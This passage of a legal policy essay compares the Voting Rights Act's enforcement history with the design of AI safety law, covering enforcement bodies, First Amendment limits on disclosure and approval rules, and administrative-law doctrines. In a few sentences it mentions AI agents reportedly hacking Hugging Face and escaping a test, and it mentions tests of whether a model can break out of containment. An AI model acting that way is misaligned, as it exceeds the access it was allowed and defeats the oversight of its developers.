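Judges have no army, so their rulings depend on powerful people choosing to comply. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why they ever comply. James Madison, one of the Constitution's main designers, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. He put more faith in structure, the rules about who makes decisions and how.

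Slaveholders also doubted that a written right to own slaves would hold back a hostile North, so they relied on having as many slave states as free states in the Senate. That balance lasted about thirty years, until Congress admitted California as a free state.

Levinson thinks structure probably lasts longer than rights. An institution such as the Senate decides many questions, so a group that loses one vote has a reason to keep the institution and try to win the next. People also invest in institutions, and an institution can strengthen the groups that defend it. Levinson presents this only as a plausible hypothesis. Congress has let Presidents take over much of its power to start wars, which counts against the hypothesis. In a response to Levinson's article, Chafetz adds that some people accept constitutional limits because they believe they ought to.

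The Voting Rights Act put Black southerners on the rolls, and their votes gave members of Congress a reason to renew it. The southern constitutions of 1890 to 1908 had disenfranchised most Black voters, which removed much of the electorate that had reason to oppose those constitutions.

An AI enforcement body might also gain defenders. Developers that had paid to comply would not want their rivals to escape the same costs, and independent evaluators would depend on the law for work. But successful developers would have more money each year to spend on weakening the law. That is a good reason to set up the body early and give it funding that doesn't depend on an annual vote. In 1872 Congress stopped Reconstruction enforcement from growing by refusing to provide more money.

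### How AI safety differs from voting

There is no established literature comparing the Fifteenth Amendment with AI safety law, and the nearest work addresses other questions. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* is a model bill on discrimination and other harms from algorithms. *Algorithmic Elections*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, examines how officials use AI to purge voter records, verify mail ballots and draw districts.

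The Amendment restrains governments, while AI safety duties fall mostly on companies. A state that lost in court could pass another law, and often had its own judges and police on its side. A company like OpenAI can't pass laws, which weakens the case for advance review as broad as the Voting Rights Act's original preclearance. But a developer can still rewrite its safety framework quickly, so some advance review makes sense for the most dangerous decisions.

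A constitutional principle modeled on the Fifteenth Amendment would not bind private developers, which strengthens the case for a statute. In *James v. Bowman*, the Supreme Court even struck down a voting law because it applied to private citizens.

**Hidden risks.** Jackson Giles knew that the registrar had turned him away, but a person whom an AI model puts at risk may never find out. Even the developer may be slow to notice, as OpenAI allegedly was when its agents hacked Hugging Face. Voters in a carefully split district may also need a statistician to show them what they have lost, but an AI risk that has not yet caused harm is even harder to detect from outside. Federal courts also generally won't hear a plaintiff who has suffered no concrete injury and faces only a speculative one.

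Private lawsuits were a major means of enforcing the Voting Rights Act, but they would play a smaller role in enforcing AI safety commitments. Somebody needs the power to inspect a developer before there is a victim who can complain. This is probably the strongest argument in the comparison for an enforcement body.

The United States took 95 years to make the Amendment work in the South. Many people died without ever voting, but the country could still correct its mistake. Some AI disasters might not allow that. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis, Mark and Scher (2025), two researchers at AI safety organizations, observe that governments usually act after a catastrophe. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that waiting for a catastrophe could be fatal with a system more intelligent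 than people.

If they are right, the case for checking models in advance becomes much stronger. But we cannot tell from the history of voting how likely such a disaster is, and the case weakens if the chance is very remote. A short timetable also makes drafting mistakes like the one in *Reese* more serious, since Congress may not have time to repair them.

Congress needs no constitutional amendment to regulate AI developers, because it can already regulate interstate commerce, and training and selling a frontier model is plainly commercial. It did need the Fifteenth Amendment's enforcement clause to pass anything like the Voting Rights Act, because before 1870 the Constitution left voting qualifications largely to the states.

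Civil rights law shows how useful Congress's commerce power is for regulating private businesses. In 1883 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination by hotels and theaters, mainly because the Fourteenth Amendment restrains states, not private owners. Congress passed a similar ban in 1964, relying on its commerce power, and the Supreme Court upheld it that December.

Unlike the Fifteenth Amendment, an AI principle would therefore not give Congress authority, but it could guide officials and judges in cases the specific rules didn't cover, as Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does. This strengthens the case for passing a statute without first adopting a broad principle. A statute based on the commerce power would also avoid the problem in *Callais*, where the Court limited the Voting Rights Act by reading the Amendment narrowly.

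In 1965 the federal government overrode states that were denying people the vote. With AI, California and New York have passed safety laws, and federal officials have tried to override them. The national government is not always the better protector, and it did little to protect Black voters for most of the 95 years before the Voting Rights Act. The Act's federal examiners succeeded in registering Black voters partly because they did not answer to the local officials and white voters who wanted Black applicants turned away.

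A state attorney general may be similarly independent of AI developers, although California, where most leading American developers are based, has a lot to lose if they leave. The reversal weakens the case for relying on a single national enforcement body, but not for a federal statute, which could set a national minimum and let states enforce it or go further.

### When a safety law regulates speech

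The First Amendment protects freedom of speech against Congress and the states, and AI companies have begun to use it against disclosure laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, but said there was "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and the company appealed.

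The outcome may depend on which test the courts apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

| Test | What the government must show | Usual result for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny, the default when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | It fails |
| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | The law directly serves a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | It can survive |
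| *Zauderer*, for some commercial disclosures | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | It survives |

Courts used to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to most factual disclosures by businesses. Bernal applied the more demanding *Central Hudson* test instead, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, has gone further in other cases. It applied strict scrutiny to a law that made online companies report on risks to children, because the law required them to give opinions about what content was harmful.

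Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on the xAI appeal could undo disclosure laws across the country. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be vulnerable because they make developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve judgment as well as fact. The Ninth Circuit has let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations but has temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. An assessment of AI risk looks more like a report on financial risk than a report on emissions.

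Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require developers to disclose facts connected to the product. For example, a law could require a developer to publish which tests it ran and how the model scored, without making it describe its model as dangerous. Rules about conduct should be even safer from First Amendment challenges, because a rule such as an order to keep hacking tests off the open internet does not make a developer say anything. This gives legislators another reason to regulate what developers do as well as what they publish.

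### Could the government withhold approval?

Requiring approval before release raises a harder question, because a court might treat it as a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of an AI model counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect it to protect text that people produce with a model, as the user's speech rather than the model's.

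They think an approval system could survive even if the First Amendment applies. Courts accept licensing of speech if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, a judge can review the decision, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. The last condition conflicts with an AI version of preclearance, which would put the burden of proof on the developer.

Congress could avoid the conflict if judges saw the law as content-neutral, because the full set of safeguards would then not apply. A test of whether a model can break out of a sealed computer looks like regulation of conduct, but a test of whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon depends on what the text says and might trigger strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher suggest that such a rule could still survive strict scrutiny, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful training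 for designated terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. They expect judges to find the danger of biological weapons more convincing than the danger of losing control of AI. In September 2025, they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The government can now cite the Hugging Face hack as a real example of agents escaping a test, though not of a catastrophe.

It would be safest to design the approval process to survive either way. The law could require the developer to submit the evidence and the enforcement body to prove in court that a refusal was justified. This process would be weaker than the Voting Rights Act's, but a court would be less likely to strike it down.

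Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend in court. The government would normally have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed that test in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A federal judge did block a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

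### Why Congress would have to be specific

American administrative law also makes a bare principle risky. If Congress told an existing agency to keep AI "safe" and the agency started licensing frontier models, a court might strike down the licensing. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to shift power generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous one.

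Mark and Scher conclude that no federal agency now has the authority to restrict the release of frontier models, and that "Congress must act". Together, these two federal doctrines strongly favor a specific statute over a general mandate. The statute would not have to list every test, but it should clearly say that the agency may require approval, inspect models and stop a release. The proposal to start with broad principles and let regulators fill in the details would therefore be harder to carry out in the United States than in Europe. State agencies don't face these two doctrines, although the First Amendment binds them too.

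The other problem is that federal rulemaking is slow. A major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days or more in public comment, and another 90 days in final review, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If the agency wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions, it may also need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The steps Mark and Scher list for that approval add up to 268 days. If an agency had to repeat the process for each new safety test, it would often be regulating models from the year before.

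They want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", but relying on that exception is risky. One court accepted it for a 2003 rule on pilots who posed security risks, but a judge in another case blocked the federal COVID-19 mask mandate for public transportation, partly because the government had misused the exception.

A complete exemption would go too far, because public comment lets outsiders point out a bad test before it becomes law, and an agency that can change any rule overnight can also weaken one overnight. Congress could instead let the agency update test scores and technical methods within a few weeks if it publishes its reasons, and require the full procedure for new duties and for any change that relaxes an existing safeguard.
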